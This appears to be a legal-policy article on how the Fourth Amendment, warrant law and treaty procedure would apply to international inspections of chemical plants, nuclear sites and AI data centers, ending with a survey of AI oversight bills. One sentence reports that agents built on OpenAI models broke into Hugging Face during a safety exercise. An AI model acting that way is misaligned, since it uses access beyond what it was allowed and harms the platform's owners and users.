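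Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond, and his reading is the more persuasive one, since the statute's definition contains no exception for small or local uses. He would have struck it down as applied to her. In his view, the Constitution lets Congress pass laws that help the President *make* treaties, such as laws that pay for negotiators, but a treaty does not give Congress new power to carry out the President's promises. Justice Clarence Thomas joined that opinion and added that the treaty power itself covers only matters of international intercourse. Justice Samuel Alito would also have limited treaties to subjects of legitimate international concern.

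*Holland* survived only because six justices did not rule on it. The Court left open whether Congress can use a treaty to pass a law it could not otherwise pass, and whether the Constitution limits the subjects of treaties.

This uncertainty matters less for inspections than for Bond's crime. A factory that sells chemicals across state lines falls within Congress's ordinary power over commerce, so Congress probably wouldn't need *Holland* to let inspectors in. *Bond* does make a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection slightly harder to get, because a toxic chemical held by someone with a private grudge may no longer be enough to show a violation of the Act, though a store of mustard gas still would be.

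### Why the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons

While American officials were setting up the chemical inspections, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a similar system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still had no means of verification. After more than six years, they had a draft protocol that required governments to declare certain laboratories and plants. It also provided for visits to those sites and investigations of suspected violations.

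On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a government that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials were particularly worried about risks to defensive research on germs, the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, and the informal agreements by which friendly governments restrict exports of dangerous materials.

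These reasons resemble a complaint about the chemical treaty that Lugar had mocked in 1997, that its inspections were both too tough and not tough enough. The complaint is more convincing for biology. A chemical weapons program needs tonnes of material, so inspectors can compare quantities with a plant's records. But a laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample, destroy it before a visit, and use the same equipment to make a vaccine the next day. Inspectors whose instruments can identify an illegal microbe might also learn what makes a company's legal microbes valuable.

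Mahley's principal reasons did not include the Fourth Amendment, but other critics raised constitutional objections. They argued that the closely regulated business exception, which allows inspectors to enter without a warrant, did not cover drug and biotechnology companies because they had no long history of close regulation. Wingfield and Coyne answered that the arrangements for chemical inspections could be reused almost unchanged, including the two kinds of warrant, the American escorts and the rule against sending samples abroad. They also hoped that testing air samples might make some searches unnecessary, but this would help only if an inspector could collect the air without entering the building.

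Congress could probably have written a constitutional statute. The administration had decided the inspections weren't worth having, so the protocol never reached the Senate and no statute was needed.

### The Additional Protocol and its national security exclusion

The same administration accepted a different inspection agreement, an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that governments don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which requires governments to report more of their nuclear activity and gives inspectors access to more places. In the United States, these include uranium mines and private factories that make certain nuclear equipment.

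The United States signed its own version in June 1998. The Senate gave its consent in March 2004, Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, and the agreement entered into force on January 6, 2009. The process took more than ten years, but the government had the statute and regulations ready before it made a binding commitment, unlike with the CWC, where it committed first and then spent three years in default.

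The 2006 act borrows heavily from the 1998 Act, including the written notice, the owner's right to refuse consent, the administrative warrant and the ban on escorts from the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA. There are some important differences:

| | 1998 Act (chemical) | 2006 act (nuclear) |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant when a visit follows from suspicion | Criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection | Administrative warrant |
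| Entry with neither consent nor a warrant | No provision | Allowed on notice of two hours or less, if consistent with the Fourth Amendment |
| Inspectors' nationality | The President may object to individuals | Nationals of countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism may not inspect |
| National security | The President may refuse any inspection | The agreement itself excludes certain activities |

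The short-notice rule applies when IAEA inspectors are already at a nuclear site and ask to see another part of it. Such sites operate under federal licenses and detailed safety rules, so they fit the closely regulated business exception about as well as any business could. In *Dewey*, Justice Marshall used nuclear power as his example of a new, closely regulated industry.

Using administrative warrants is more questionable when a particular site is under suspicion. The IAEA may request access to resolve an inconsistency in a government's reports, and such a request is based on doubt about a site rather than on a neutral inspection plan. A judge could still rely on specific evidence of a problem there, as *Barlow's* allows. Congress evidently thought this was enough for technical questions from an international agency, as opposed to accusations from a rival government.

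The agreement also provides for managed access, which lets the United States ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, or meet safety and security requirements. These arrangements must still let the IAEA obtain credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

Article 1(b) of the agreement excludes any case in which the protocol would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States, or to places and information associated with them. The US government decides what qualifies. The 2006 act made part of this exclusion mandatory by barring the government from declaring any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or opening one to inspection under the protocol.

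In practice, the exclusion in Article 1(b) of the IAEA agreement may keep inspectors out of more places than section 6727, the refusal clause in the 1998 Act, which no President is known to have used. The IAEA accepted the exclusion when it signed the agreement, so the United States can use it to keep inspectors out of a weapons laboratory without breaking the agreement. The other members of the CWC never agreed to section 6727, so a President who used it to block a required challenge inspection would be breaking the treaty.

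The IAEA could accept the exclusion because the United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors in an American laboratory would not be looking for a forbidden arsenal. The United States volunteered for inspections largely to persuade other countries to accept them and to show that its own nuclear industry would bear similar burdens. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons do not get the same exclusion, so they can't copy it as they might copy section 6727. The CWC bans chemical weapons for every member, including the United States, and a similar exclusion there would have let each government close the buildings where a violation was most likely to inspectors.

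## Applying the Fourth Amendment to inspections of AI data centers

No court has ruled on an international inspection of an AI data center, so any legal answer has to come from cases about warehouses, hotels, phones and chemical plants.

Published proposals would mainly have inspectors count a data center's AI chips and check their serial numbers, read power and network logs for signs of a large training run, examine what the chips are running, and install monitors that stay after the inspectors leave. Some proposals would also keep people on site. One is a draft treaty on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. Article IX of the treaty would keep auditors from an international agency inside selected high-risk organizations, including some that used to do AI research.

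### One building and five parties

Take an invented data center in Ohio. An investment company owns the building and supplies its power and cooling. A cloud operator leases the whole building, has filled it with 20,000 of its own AI chips, and rents computing time to three tenants:

- An AI developer uses 12,000 chips to train a large model.
- A drug company uses 5,000 to simulate how molecules bind, and keeps its own encryption keys.
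- A hospital group uses the other 3,000 to read medical scans.

Suppose the United States has joined a treaty that limits the size of training runs, and an international team arrives at a data center with American escorts to check compliance. The team would need an American statute or court order to get through a locked door, so the Fourth Amendment would probably limit the team as it limits federal officials. Koplow took this view in 1988. The table gives the most likely answer for each demand the team might make.

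| Demand | Is it a search? | Whose rights? | Who can consent? | What would serve after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips and read serial numbers | Yes, in closed server halls | The operator's | The operator | Administrative warrant |
| Read power and network logs | Courts usually treat it as a demand for records | The operator's, and perhaps the tenants' if the logs are detailed | The operator | A reporting rule, or a subpoena the operator can challenge |
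| Examine code, data or models | Yes | Each tenant's, for its own material | That tenant | Administrative warrant for a declared developer chosen neutrally; criminal search warrant for a suspect |
| Install a monitor | Yes | The operator's, and those of any tenant whose material the monitor reads | All of them | Neither kind of warrant fits well |

### Counting chips and reading serial numbers

Inspectors would need consent or a warrant to count chips in a server hall, because the halls are closed to the public and *See* requires one or the other for entry to the closed parts of a business. Reading the serial numbers may be a further search. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), a police officer who had lawfully entered an apartment after a shooting moved stereo equipment to read its serial numbers. The Supreme Court held that moving the equipment to expose the numbers was a separate search, although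 copying them down was not a seizure. AI chips sit inside servers, so a warrant would have to authorize inspectors to open the servers. The operator could make this less disruptive by having its software list the chips and letting inspectors open a few servers at random.

The operator holds most of the Fourth Amendment rights because it owns the chips and controls the halls. The building's owner has given up possession for the length of the lease, so it has a claim only to the areas it still runs, such as the generator rooms. Customers that rent computing time would have trouble objecting to a count of the chips, because the operator may move their work from one machine to another. A customer that rented a locked cage for its own servers would have a much stronger claim.

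A data center's owner can't consent to a search on the operator's behalf. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), a landlord let police into a rented house where he suspected that someone was making whiskey, and the Supreme Court threw out the evidence because the tenant had not agreed. The 1998 Act lets officials get permission from the owner, the operator, an occupant or whoever is running the site. At a chemical plant, these people usually work for the same company. At the Ohio data center they work for different companies, so an official who took the word "or" literally could get the owner's permission and then carry out an unconstitutional search. An AI statute should name the party whose consent counts for each kind of access.

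### Reports, subpoenas and the operator's logs

Officials can often get power and network logs without entering a data center, by requiring the operator to send them. The Fourth Amendment restricts such demands much less than it restricts entry. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission make companies file reports on whether they were obeying an earlier order. The Court required only that the agency have authority to make the demand, that the demand be reasonably definite, and that the information be relevant. In 1974 the Court upheld a rule that made banks report large cash transactions. Officials didn't need a warrant or suspicion in either case.

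A company must still have a chance to object before it suffers a penalty. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused faced arrest on the spot, up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the inspection clause, 5–4, because it gave owners no opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The ruling did not affect the duty to keep the register.

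Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, thought this opportunity would burden the police very little. An officer can fill in an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without any evidence of a violation. Most owners will comply, and one who suspects harassment can ask for a ruling canceling the subpoena. An officer who reasonably fears that the owner will alter the register can guard it until the hearing. By the Justice Department's count, federal agencies had about 335 separate powers to issue such subpoenas in 2002.

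Congress could treat the Ohio operator the same way. It could require a quarterly report on how many chips the building holds, how much power they draw, and which customers used more than a set amount of computing. It could also let the Commerce Department subpoena the underlying logs. An operator that objected would get a hearing and would have to preserve the logs until then. The new law would have to fit with the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what cloud companies may tell the government about their customers, but Congress could amend that act if the two conflicted.

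Electricity readings could still raise a Fourth Amendment problem if they are detailed enough. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city utility searched people's homes when its meters recorded their electricity use every fifteen minutes, because the readings revealed what was happening inside, but it found the search reasonable. Businesses have weaker privacy claims than homes. A monthly total for the Ohio building would raise no serious objection, but second-by-second readings for one tenant's chips might if an expert could use them to work out how the tenant trained its models.

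The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for cloud companies in January 2024. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article on the constitutional limits of such schemes, the draft would have required a company to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The company would also have had to supply the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses. President Trump has since revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

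Lu also asks whether a forced report would violate the First Amendment, which protects people from being made to speak as well as from censorship. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose facts in a commercial setting if the facts are uncontroversial and the burden is modest. A duty to report customer names and hours of chip use would meet that standard. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers is harder to defend, because the operator would have to give an uncertain opinion about a model it may not be able to see. The Ohio operator could safely report that the developer had used 12,000 chips for 90 days and let officials judge what the model could do.

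### *Carpenter*, *Chatrie* and records in the cloud

A subpoena to the operator addresses only the operator's rights. The tenants may also have rights in the same records, though until recently the third-party doctrine would probably have defeated their claims. Under that doctrine, a person generally has no Fourth Amendment claim over information given to someone else. In 1976 the Supreme Court applied it to a bank customer's checks and deposit slips, and in 1979 to the numbers a telephone subscriber dialed.

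*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the rule. Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over a week of records that showed roughly where a suspect's phone had been. The Court held that this was a search because the records gave an intimate picture of the man's life and a person who carries a phone can hardly avoid creating them.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended that protection. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police got a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that this was not a search because police had taken only two hours of data and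 Chatrie had chosen to turn on the tracking feature.

Six justices disagreed, five of them in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. She wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies however little information officials collect. She also thought that people don't truly share their movements with a company just by using an ordinary phone feature, especially one that Google had pressed them to turn on without explaining how closely it would track them.

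In the passage most useful to the Ohio tenants, Kagan likened location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) thinks this passage may extend the warrant requirement to other kinds of cloud data, although the Court did not need the comparison to decide the case. If the firm is right, a developer that stores its training code on the operator's machines keeps its rights in the code, and inspectors could not get around those rights by asking to see only five minutes of the developer's work.

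It is less clear how much the ruling helps companies. Both cases were about people's movements, and a company has no comparable personal movements to keep private. Even the main dissent, by Justice Samuel Alito, described the newly protected category as "sensitive personal information" (quoted in Bomboy 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). But companies already had Fourth Amendment rights in their private files and premises, and the third-party doctrine was the main obstacle to asserting those rights over data stored in the cloud.

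Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the sixth vote, would drop the privacy test and ask whether officials had searched someone's own "papers" or "effects". His approach would help the tenants with files they own, such as a trained model, but not with the operator's power log, because it never belonged to them.

Lu, writing before *Chatrie*, argued that customers have no claim over usage figures because cloud companies use them for routine business purposes. She is probably right about the result, but her reason is too weak, since wireless carriers also kept Carpenter's records for business purposes and the Court still protected those records. A better reason is that a bill for 5,000 chips reveals little about anyone, and the customer knows that the operator measures its usage.

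Lower courts also disagree about "reverse" requests, which are orders that start from a description instead of a name. An order to identify every tenant that used more than 10,000 chips for a month would be one example, and asking a search engine who looked up a certain address is another. According to Paul, Weiss, Colorado's highest court required a warrant for that kind of search in 2023, but Pennsylvania's highest court did not in 2025. A reporting rule based on chip use would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge, because the number of chips people rent reveals much less about them than their searches, which can reveal their thoughts.

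The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. The warrant let the police decide which of the 19 users to pursue and gave them very little guidance on how to choose. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held the later steps unlawful for that reason. She noted that the police had first asked for more data on all 19 and had narrowed the list only because Google insisted. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina blog NC Criminal Law, observes that nobody yet knows whether a warrant of this type can be valid.

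An AI inspection would naturally follow similar steps, from anonymous logs for all three tenants to a closer look at one. The safest course is to write the criteria for each step into the warrant, or to go back to the judge before each new step.

### Looking at what a tenant is running

Google has since moved its location records onto users' own devices and says it can no longer answer warrants for them. Cloud companies can put themselves in much the same position. According to Lu, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides data from the cloud company even while the chips process it. The drug company in Ohio uses both, so the operator can truthfully tell inspectors that it doesn't know what those 5,000 chips are doing.

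The Supreme Court has not decided whether encryption by itself creates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu thinks it can, and compares encrypting a file to locking a briefcase. Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from translating what they lawfully hold. After *Chatrie*, the tenants may not need to show that encryption creates this expectation, because the Court protected Chatrie's location records even though Google could read them.

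#### Consent through the operator

Someone who shares a place can consent to a search of it only if he has joint access or control, and an operator without the keys has neither over the drug company's data. A contract might give the operator more authority, but Lu finds the courts divided. One federal court held that a Microsoft customer had agreed to searches of his stored files by accepting the company's terms of service. An appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that an email provider's right to look at messages did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. Another federal court treated terms of service as consent only where they clearly warned that the company would help the police.

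Lu found no such warning in the terms of the three large cloud companies, so the operator probably can't rely on a standard contract. A specific inspection clause would be stronger, particularly against a business. Most of the decided cases involved individuals who may not have read the terms, whereas an AI developer whose lawyers negotiated the contract could hardly claim to have missed the clause.

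#### Ordering the operator to look

Congress might instead order the operator to examine its tenants' work and report anything suspicious. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private searches, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can become the government's agent.

The closest cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to search. Several appeals courts have therefore treated companies that search voluntarily as private parties. By the same reasoning, the Ohio operator could report a forbidden training run that it already knew about. If a statute required it to read its tenants' files, which the large cloud companies don't appear to do now, it would probably be acting for the government and would need consent or a warrant, like any inspector. Courts disagree about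 whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has seen. That dispute would matter if the operator used software to classify its tenants' work.

The operator would also have to build a backdoor into its service before it could read the drug company's data. Lu argues that ordering the operator to write one would be compelled speech, because courts have treated some computer code as speech and the operator would be contradicting its own privacy promises. She expects a court to reject a backdoor that covers every customer, since few customers are training dangerous models and those few could encrypt their data themselves or split the work into smaller jobs.

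Her points about breadth and evasion are persuasive, but her speech argument is weaker. Many courts distinguish code that expresses an idea from code that just makes a machine do something, and a decryption tool looks mostly like the second kind. The most prominent dispute, over the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple write software to get into a gunman's iPhone, ended without a ruling because the FBI found another way in.

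Officials can avoid the backdoor by directing the demand to the drug company, which holds the keys. The warrant must then be limited to that tenant. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender also searched a customer, and the Supreme Court held that the warrant did not cover him. A warrant for the drug company's simulations would likewise not allow inspectors to look at the hospital's scans, even on the same machine.

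### Whether AI computing is a closely regulated business

Inspectors might not need a warrant if AI computing fell within the closely regulated business exception. *Patel* makes this unlikely for data centers in general. Los Angeles had argued that hotels were closely regulated. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years (liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards), and that hotels, unlike these, "are not intrinsically dangerous". It added that almost any business premises can be used for a bad purpose, and that hotels' licenses, taxes and sanitary rules resembled those of many other businesses. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, a SCOTUSblog analysis published on the day of the decision, Little wrote that the Court appeared to be restricting the exception.

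A data center is more like a hotel than a mine. Its customers decide what happens inside, and most of what they do is harmless. It is subject to the same building codes, taxes and electrical rules as other businesses.

Training the largest models is a better candidate for treatment as a closely regulated industry, since *Dewey* left room for new and dangerous industries. If Congress licensed developers, found that their largest models could cause serious harm, and set safety standards and an inspection schedule, a court might accept the comparison with mining. A statute that only authorized inspections would not be enough. Sotomayor remarked that Los Angeles had been wise not to claim that its register ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated.

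Even a licensed developer could argue that warrantless inspections are unnecessary under *Burger*'s test. In *Patel*, Los Angeles argued that hotels would falsify their registers if they had time to go to court. The Court replied that police could guard the register, or get a warrant without telling the owner. An AI developer can delete a log in seconds, so surprise matters more in a data center than in a hotel. But it can't quickly hide 12,000 chips or three months of electricity use. The Court also faulted the ordinance for letting the police decide which hotels to inspect and how often, so an AI statute would have to settle both in advance.

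The exception would then cover at most the developer's training run, and the drug company and the hospital would keep their right to insist on a warrant.

### Which of the 1998 warrant clauses transfer

The routine warrant in section 6725 would work for the Ohio building if Congress first put the warrant's preconditions in place. The site must be required to report data, so Congress would need to make data centers above a certain size declare themselves. The treaty would have to specify which chips counted and adjust the threshold as chips became more powerful. A threshold of 5,000 current chips would cover the Ohio building. A random draw among the declared sites could make the selection of sites neutral, as it does for Schedule 3 chemical plants. Congress would also need to cap the number of visits to each site and limit their length and scope.

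However, a neutral rule for selecting a building does not determine which tenant's work inspectors can examine. If they wanted to examine that work as well as count chips, they would need another neutral rule, such as randomly sampling all computing jobs above a certain size. The warrant's list of items to be searched would have to distinguish between tenants.

Congress would also have to drop or narrow the U.S. Code's exclusion for research data. At a commercial chemical plant, inspectors can usually do their work without the research files. An AI developer's code, training data and test results are nearly all research data, so copying the exclusion could leave inspectors able to check little more than the number of chips.

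The challenge warrant is harder to apply to AI data centers because it depends on evidence of a crime, and no federal law appears to make it a crime to train a model above a certain size. Until Congress passes such a law, a judge would have no basis for the warrant, and a tenant could refuse to let inspectors see its files.

Suppose Congress passed such a law, and a foreign government then accused the drug company of using its simulations to hide a forbidden training run. Inspectors at a suspect chemical plant can look for a compound that has almost no innocent use, but five thousand chips running at full power have many, and the electricity bill may look much the same for all of them. The FBI would need more specific evidence, such as a former employee's account or proof that the company had bought large amounts of training data. An innocent company might prefer to consent and show the inspectors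 a sample of its jobs.

Congress could set an easier standard by allowing administrative warrants for inspections prompted by suspicion, as it did in the 2006 nuclear act. Under *Barlow's*, officials would still need specific evidence of a violation.

### Monitors and resident inspectors

Both warrants in the 1998 Act must state when the inspection will start and finish, so neither suits a monitor that stays in place and reads network traffic year-round. Installing the monitor may itself be a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, and five justices held that this was a search because the police had physically intruded on his property. A sensor that inspectors attached to the operator's cables would raise the same objection, even if it measured only the volume of traffic.

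If the sensor could read the tenants' data, it would be close to a wiretap. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let a judge approve two months of eavesdropping at a time, partly because officials could carry out a long series of searches after showing probable cause only once. Congress then limited federal wiretap orders to 30 days and required a new application for each extension. Monthly renewals might work for one suspect, but would hardly be practical for every large data center in the country.

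AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, compares older inspection systems as models for AI. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. American warrant law best suits the OPCW's short visits. The owner of the missile plant at Magna cooperated with the Soviet inspectors who lived nearby, and the inspectors stayed out of the production buildings. An auditor inside an AI developer's offices would see far more than they did.

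The United States allows permanent oversight of some private businesses. Federal inspectors work inside slaughterhouses during slaughter, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Businesses in both industries need detailed federal permission to operate. A strict licensing system might support resident auditors at an active AI developer. It would offer much weaker support at organizations that had given up AI research, as some covered by Article IX would have, because they would no longer need the license.

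Smokestack monitoring is a better model for the Ohio building. Many power plants must run instruments that measure their emissions and send the readings to the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress could similarly require the operator to install approved meters for power and chip use and report the results. Inspectors would visit periodically to check the seals, with a routine warrant if the operator refused entry. Lu favors a related method in which the chips record how much computing took place and where, without exposing the customer's data. Most of the monitoring would then fall under the looser rule for reports, though a meter can't show what the drug company is computing.

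### Model weights as trade secrets

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Someone who copies them has most of what is needed to run the model without paying to train it. Weights that a developer keeps secret probably qualify as trade secrets, since federal law protects technical information that is valuable because others don't have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. They could then count as property under the takings rule in *Monsanto*. Weights that the developer has published are not trade secrets.

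Model weights are easier to steal than a chemical process. An inspector at a chemical plant might remember a temperature setting, but someone with access to the right machine in a data center could copy an entire model. Paying the developer afterwards would not recover the copy. A leak of the developer's methods would also be hard to trace. The 1998 Act lets a court consider whether similar technology emerged elsewhere after an inspection, but AI developers often reach similar results independently.

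Managed access would help because inspectors rarely need the weights. The developer could instead give them a hash of the weights file, a short string of characters computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered it. Inspectors could use the hash later to check that the developer had not replaced the model. Inspectors could not tell from the hash how the developer trained the model, so the developer might also have to rerun a short part of the training while they watched, using machines in the building that have no outside connection. The warrant could then state that the weights must not leave the developer's control.

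### Consent as a condition of a license or contract

Section 6712 bans trading contracts or benefits for a waiver of rights only under the CWC, so Congress could allow such trades for AI and seek consent to inspections in advance.

In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court accepted advance consent to inspection in a federal contract. A Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts, and the Court held that he had given up any claim to privacy in business documents related to the contract. On that reasoning, the government could use a contract to require the Ohio developer to open the systems it used for defense work. A clause opening all of its commercial training to foreign inspectors would be harder to defend, because courts are wary of conditions that have little to do with what the government is paying for.

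A license could cover developers that have no federal contracts. The gun dealer in *Biswell* accepted a license knowing that inspectors would examine his guns. Similarly, a license to train models above a certain size could require the developer to admit inspectors to those training runs. A license to operate a data center would bind only the operator.

Congress might try to extend the duty by making cloud companies put an inspection clause in every customer's contract. The hospital would then have to accept the clause or give up cloud computing, and a court could well doubt that the hospital had consented freely. The *Chatrie* majority was reluctant to treat turning on a phone feature as a free choice to share information. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the clause only for customers that use more than 10,000 chips, which in the Ohio building would cover only the developer.

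## The votes and the form of agreement an AI inspection regime would need

Congress would have to pass a statute before inspectors could enter the Ohio data center over the operator's objection, whatever the President had agreed with other countries. The form of the international agreement determines how many votes its supporters would need in addition to those needed to pass the statute.

### A treaty, an act of Congress or the President alone

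A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator took part, and Congress would then have to pass a separate implementing statute, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A congressional-executive agreement is an international agreement that both houses of Congress approve by ordinary majorities. One bill could approve the agreement, require data centers to report and create the warrant procedure, so the United States would not bind itself before its officials had the power to comply. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so this route saves fewer votes than it seems to. Congress can waive that rule in advance, as it has for many trade agreements. The Senate passed the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, short of the two-thirds majority a treaty would have needed.

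Congress also approved an arms control agreement this way in 1972, when it passed a joint resolution approving the Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union, which froze both countries' long-range missile launchers for five years. Legal scholars disagree about whether an act of Congress can always replace a treaty, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. As with chemical plants, Congress's power over commerce is probably enough to authorize AI inspections without a treaty.

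The President can also act alone, by making either an executive agreement, which binds the United States in international law, or a political commitment, which has no legal force. Neither gives him power over an unwilling company. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that President George W. Bush could not make state courts carry out an international court's ruling, even though a treaty obliged the United States to comply. An order to admit foreign inspectors would probably fail too unless an existing statute supported it.

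The closest existing statute may be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. It has let the President demand reports and inspect premises for the act's purposes, and President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require developers to report their largest training runs. But the act's purposes concern supplies for national defense, and a court would probably not read them to cover foreign inspections under a treaty.

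| Form | Approval | Binding on the United States | Power over an unwilling company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators if all vote | Yes | None until Congress passes a statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, usually with 60 senators to end debate | Yes | Whatever the same act provides, within the Fourth Amendment |
| Executive agreement | The President | Yes | Only what existing statutes and contracts provide |
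| Political commitment | The President | No | Only what existing statutes and contracts provide |

The President, acting alone, could still open government data centers to inspectors and arrange visits to companies that agreed. Trying this before asking the Senate for votes might show whether inspectors can learn anything useful from chip counts and power logs.

### Whether a training cap limits armaments

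The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 restricts the President's choice of form. Under 22 U.S.C. § 2573, officials may not use that act or any other to commit the United States to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments, except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. A treaty or a congressional-executive agreement would satisfy the rule, but a binding agreement by the President alone would not. The President might argue that the rule did not apply because he was acting under his constitutional powers and not under a statute.

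Condition 25 of the 1997 resolution leaves out the second option, because in it the U.S. Senate "declares its intention" to consider such agreements only as treaties. The resolution lists this among the conditions that bind the President, but it describes only what the Senate plans to do. A later Senate can change this plan, and the House never agreed to it. The Senate took much the same position when it consented to the New START nuclear treaty in 2010, so a senator who wanted the higher threshold would have precedents to cite.

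A cap on AI training may not count as a limit on "armaments", which ordinarily means weapons. If the cap applied only to commercial developers, the armed forces could still train any model they wanted, and neither rule would seem to apply. But a rival government would have little reason to accept a cap that exempted the US military. A cap that covered military models would limit what American forces could use for cyberattacks, intelligence and targeting.

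Even a commercial model can act much like a weapon. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the government-funded broadcaster Voice of America, describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. An agreement strict enough to be worth verifying would therefore probably fall under both rules. Congress could still approve it by ordinary legislation under section 2573, but supporters would have to persuade the Senate to set aside condition 25.

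Political commitments avoid both rules because they create no obligation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Although its subject is clearly military, such an understanding gives neither government anything to inspect.

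### Domestic auditors and foreign inspectors

In early December 2026, no leading AI company, sponsor of a major bill or White House official was known to support foreign or international inspectors in American data centers. The proposals under discussion were for auditors who would answer to the companies or to the US government.

In September, Trump signed the White House's main initiative, an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report, describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits. Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the data centers that inspectors would want to enter, did not sign.

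Trump has been hostile to anything stronger. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to watch it". His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That makes it harder to build the licensing system that could support advance consent to inspections.

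The companies have gone further than the President, at least in their public statements. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that shared safety standards were needed so that careful companies did not fall behind (quoted in Phillips 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). The same day, Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, and other companies quickly criticized the proposal.

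When a company invites an evaluator, there is no Fourth Amendment problem because the company has consented. But the company can usually withdraw its invitation, and the Chinese government has no particular reason to trust an evaluator chosen by an American company. The pledges could get developers used to having outsiders in their facilities, which may matter later, but they give no foreign government the right to send inspectors.

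Congress has been working on domestic oversight. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

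Several other bills were pending:

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency reports, incident reports to the Commerce Department, and government power to halt deployment of higher-risk models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capabilities in the most advanced systems, which the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to use |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for tracking and controlling autonomous AI agents |
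| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a new department has safety rules in place |

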